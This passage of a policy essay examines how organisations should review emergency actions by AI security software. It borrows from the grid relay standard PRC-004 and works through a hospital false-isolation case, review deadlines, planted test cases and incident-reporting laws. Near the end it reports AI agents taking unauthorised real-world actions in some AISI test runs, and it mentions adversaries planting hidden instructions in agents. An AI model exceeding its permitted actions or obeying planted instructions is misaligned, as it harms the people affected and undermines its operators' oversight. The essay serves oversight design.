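Grid companies review their own relays. Their engineers know the equipment and already have the records, which keeps the cost down, but they also decide whether their employer made a mistake. The regulator compensates for this with audits and spot checks. In British Columbia, it can ask for dated evidence, and under the standard a judgement up to 30 days late is a lower-severity violation, while one more than 60 days late is a severe violation.

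A reviewer from outside the organisation has less reason to excuse it, but takes longer to understand the system and must rely on the organisation for access. Calling one in every time the AI disconnects a laptop for ten minutes would be wasteful. The analyst on duty can decide whether to reconnect the laptop, because its owner mainly needs a quick answer. Someone who didn't set the limits on the AI's actions should judge whether those limits were right. If an action seriously hurt somebody, the reviewer should come from outside the organisation and be free to publish the findings.

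Several organisations may each hold part of the explanation for an emergency action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that interactions between AI agents from different organisations can lead to failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. If a hospital's agent cancels an order because a supplier's agent reported a false shortage, the hospital's reviewer can't inspect the supplier's agent.

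PRC-004 has a rule for shared equipment that could be adapted. A company that can't rule out a misoperation, and doesn't find the cause in its own part of the equipment, must notify the other owners. Each of them must examine its own part within 60 days of the notice or 120 days of the event, whichever is later. For AI systems, the organisations would have to sign a contract creating this duty before they needed it.

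The standard of judgement should also be set before the event. Under PRC-004, a relay that acted without need misoperated, however convincing the signal it received. This standard of correctness suits an engineer who wants fewer unnecessary shutdowns. Reviewers should judge whether a person was at fault by what that person knew at the time, and should do so before learning the outcome. A form with separate spaces for correctness and fault would discourage reviewers from treating every error as somebody's fault.

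### One deadline or several?

PRC-004's 120-day window is reasonable for a relay that acts a few times a year, but far too long for software that acts every day on thousands of computers. In the earlier example, 5,000 copies that each isolate a healthy computer once in 10,000 hours would make 1,440 wrong isolations in 120 days.

Separate deadlines for each part of a review work better than a single deadline for all of it. If reviewers must finish everything within a day, they can decide whether to release a computer, but they will have to guess why the detector failed. If they get a month, they may find the cause, but the computer's owner has to wait. An organisation might allow an hour to decide whether the action's effects may continue, three days to judge the action and the limits, and 30 days to correct the system and test the correction. It should also set a deadline, which PRC-004 lacks,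 for finding the cause or reporting why nobody has found it.

More deadlines mean more administration, because someone has to track them. For a small firm with two isolations a month, a weekly meeting may work as well, provided someone can release an isolated computer between meetings.

### When nobody finishes in time

When reviewers miss a deadline, the system usually stays as it was, so an organisation can keep an emergency power by neglecting to review it. To prevent this, the organisation can make the system's authority to take that kind of action alone expire if the review isn't finished in time. The system can still detect attacks and recommend isolations, but a person has to approve each isolation until the review is complete.

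Managers who value the automation then have a reason to pay for reviewers, much as the owner of an idle reactor does. Nobody has to accuse a colleague or prove a fault for the rule to apply, because it depends only on the date.

The main danger is that the software's authority to act could lapse during a large attack, when it takes hundreds of actions and its reviewers are busy fighting the attacker. An attacker could also provoke false alarms to create a backlog of reviews. The organisation could let a named senior manager extend the review deadline once, for a fixed time and with written reasons. It could also confine the lapse to the type of machine in the overdue case. It also needs an approver ready to take over, because a lapse would otherwise leave the machines unprotected at night.

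A rule that ends a system's authority to act when its review is late is wrong in some cases. If a relay's authority lapsed on day 121, the line would lose its protection, and no human could do the relay's job. NERC instead penalizes companies that are late, which puts pressure on the owner while the relay keeps working. Automatic braking is similar. The rule suits security containment and outage repair better, because a person can often do those jobs, though more slowly.

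Penalizing reviewers for missing a deadline also tempts them to sign off on the remaining cases at the last minute without reading them.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can test whether reviewers read the cases by planting some whose correct answers it already knows. Airport security inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and counts how many the staff report. Anthropic tested approvers the same way by replacing one prompt per session with a dangerous command.

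Suppose that over three months a hospital plants 20 wrong isolations among its genuine cases and the reviewers catch 15, or 75 per cent. If they also find 12 genuine errors and catch both kinds equally well, there were probably about 16 genuine errors, of which they missed about four. This estimate is rough because only 20 cases were planted, and the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent.

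The planted cases must include correct actions too, or a reviewer who condemned everything would get a perfect score. They also have to look real. An engineer could take the record of a genuine attack and remove the evidence that justified isolating the computer, but must then change every related log, because a careful reviewer will notice inconsistencies. Someone also has to intercept the reviewer's decision before it takes effect, so that nobody reconnects a computer or disciplines a colleague over an invented event.

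Every planted case takes up time that a reviewer could have spent on a real one, and staff may resent being tested in secret. Telling them that some cases are tests, without saying which, would ease the resentment and might improve their attention. If test cases are much more common than real errors, however, reviewers will be more alert than in ordinary work, and their scores will overstate how well they normally perform. No published study appears to have measured reviewers of emergency AI actions in this way.

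### A hospital server at 02:14

Suppose a hospital's security software is allowed to isolate any server when it estimates at least an 85 per cent chance of an attack. One Tuesday night, a contractor starts converting the laboratory's old result files to a new format. The laboratory knows, but nobody has told the security team. The software detects thousands of files changing within minutes and isolates the server that sends test results to the wards.

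| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tue 02:14 | The software isolates the server, locks the record and pages the analyst on call |
| 02:16 | An automatic message tells the wards that results have stopped and to phone the laboratory |
| 02:31 | The analyst logs in |
| 02:43 | The laboratory confirms the conversion |
| 02:52 | The analyst releases the server |
| 03:05 | The analyst requires approval for any further isolation of a clinical server |
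| 03:20 | The wards confirm that all 23 delayed results have arrived |
| 10:00 | A reviewer from another hospital opens the original log |
| Wed 15:00 | The reviewer delivers a decision |
| Next Tue 09:00 | A tested new limit takes effect |

The message at 02:16 helps patients the most. One of the 23 results shows a dangerously high potassium level, and a nurse who has read the message phones the laboratory and gets that result at 02:24. Without the message, the nurse might have assumed the test wasn't finished and waited until the server came back at 02:52.

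The analyst ends the isolation after 38 minutes without deciding whether anyone was at fault. The restriction at 03:05 then prevents a repeat on the clinical servers. Office computers keep their automatic protection, because the mistake gives little reason to doubt it there.

The reviewer first reads the log without knowing whether the attack was real. The log shows an estimate of 91 per cent, so the software acted within its limits, and the reviewer records this before learning about the contractor. The reviewer then asks whether the limits were sensible. The hospital had treated a server the wards depend on like any office file server, although it had a list of its clinical systems. The manager who approved the limits has to explain this, and the laboratory has to explain why it told nobody about the conversion.

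The decision changes the limit for clinical servers. The software may still immediately block the connections through which ransomware usually spreads, but it must leave the connection to the wards open and get the analyst's approval for full isolation. If real ransomware gets onto the server, it can therefore keep encrypting files there until the analyst answers, which took 17 minutes on Tuesday. The hospital accepts this risk because it keeps hourly copies of the results elsewhere.

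Before the new limit takes effect, engineers feed the signals from Tuesday's false alarm to the software on a copy of the server and check that results would have kept flowing. They also simulate an attack to see whether the narrower block stops it from spreading. This second test is needed because software that did nothing would pass the first.

The hospital also sends the record to the vendor, which can check whether file conversions often score that high across many customers. After 30 days, the reviewer checks whether the software has isolated any clinical server without approval and whether it has missed an attack.

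If the reviewer had fallen ill and nobody had finished the review by 02:14 on Friday, the hospital's three-day rule would have barred the software from isolating servers on its own. The analyst on call would have had to approve each isolation until someone completed the review.

### What must organisations report?

Recent AI laws require incident reports, but they cover much less than the grid standard. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and to two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and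 it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include cases where losing control of a model causes death or injury.

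On 16 October 2026, the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance's ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

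| Rule | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-004 | Every relay operation, and failures to act that staff had to correct | 120 days to judge, then 60 from finding a cause to plan a correction |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI | 15, 10 or 2 days to report |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with the most advanced models | 15 days or 24 hours to report |
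| US guidance of October 2026 | Control incidents and near-misses | No fixed deadline |

The hospital's mistaken isolation would probably fall outside all of these rules. It isn't a relay operation. It caused no serious harm, and the AI Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components that count as high-risk in critical infrastructure. SB 53 doesn't apply to a hospital or an ordinary security vendor. The software did what its operator had allowed, so this wasn't a control incident under the US guidance. Other rules, such as those on patient safety, may still require a report, but none of these AI rules would alert another hospital to the mistake.

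The US definition also excludes agents that an attacker has manipulated, because the agencies count an action as instructed if it results from hidden instructions planted by an adversary. This distinction helps an investigator determine whether the agent itself departed from its task. But if an attacker tricked security software into isolating a hospital's servers, the event would count as a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident, although the wards would lose their results either way. The executive writing in TechRadar criticises this exclusion, and also complains that the guidance is written for laboratories when about half of the recent incidents reached outsiders. His company sells security services to potential victims, but the text of the definition supports his first point.

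Even where the European and Californian laws apply, they set deadlines for notifying an authority, while PRC-004 sets deadlines for reaching a judgement and planning a correction. A developer could therefore report within 15 days and still take a year to find the cause. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay but doesn't specify a number of days.

The company that has to file the report may also be unable to determine the cause. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model's provider and the agent's provider have separate regulatory duties. Article 73 makes the agent's provider responsible for reporting, but that provider may not have the records needed to tell why the model misjudged an emergency. A contract can give the agent's provider access to these records,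 and the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities.

The US guidance is more useful as a model for the review itself. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it advises developers to preserve logs and records of actions the safeguards rejected, which would show a reviewer what an agent had tried to do. Under the guidance, people verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them. Developers investigate and pause similar agents, and before restarting they confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They also record the remaining risk they have accepted.

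A hospital could adopt much of this, but pausing similar agents would be risky if those agents protect its other servers. The guidance was written with training runs in mind, where a pause delays the developer but usually leaves nobody unprotected.

Reports to an authority don't automatically help other organisations. NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal reports from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Grid organisations are only now adding more of this exchange. A presentation published by the Texas grid operator ERCOT (2026) describes a planned annual report in which NERC's specialists will analyse misoperations in depth for other protection engineers. The first edition is due by the end of 2026.

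*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a shared record of AI incidents and near-misses. Each entry would cover the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence, how people detected and contained the incident, the effects on others, and the conditions for resuming. As an example, the article cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no resulting harm found. The tests had open internet access and reduced safeguards, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary products, but other testers could learn from how the agents got out.

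The article concedes that protected logs and careful reports may be too expensive for small developers, and suggests common templates and shared facilities. For emergency actions, the record would also need to include how long the system could have waited and what the people affected lost while the action was in effect.
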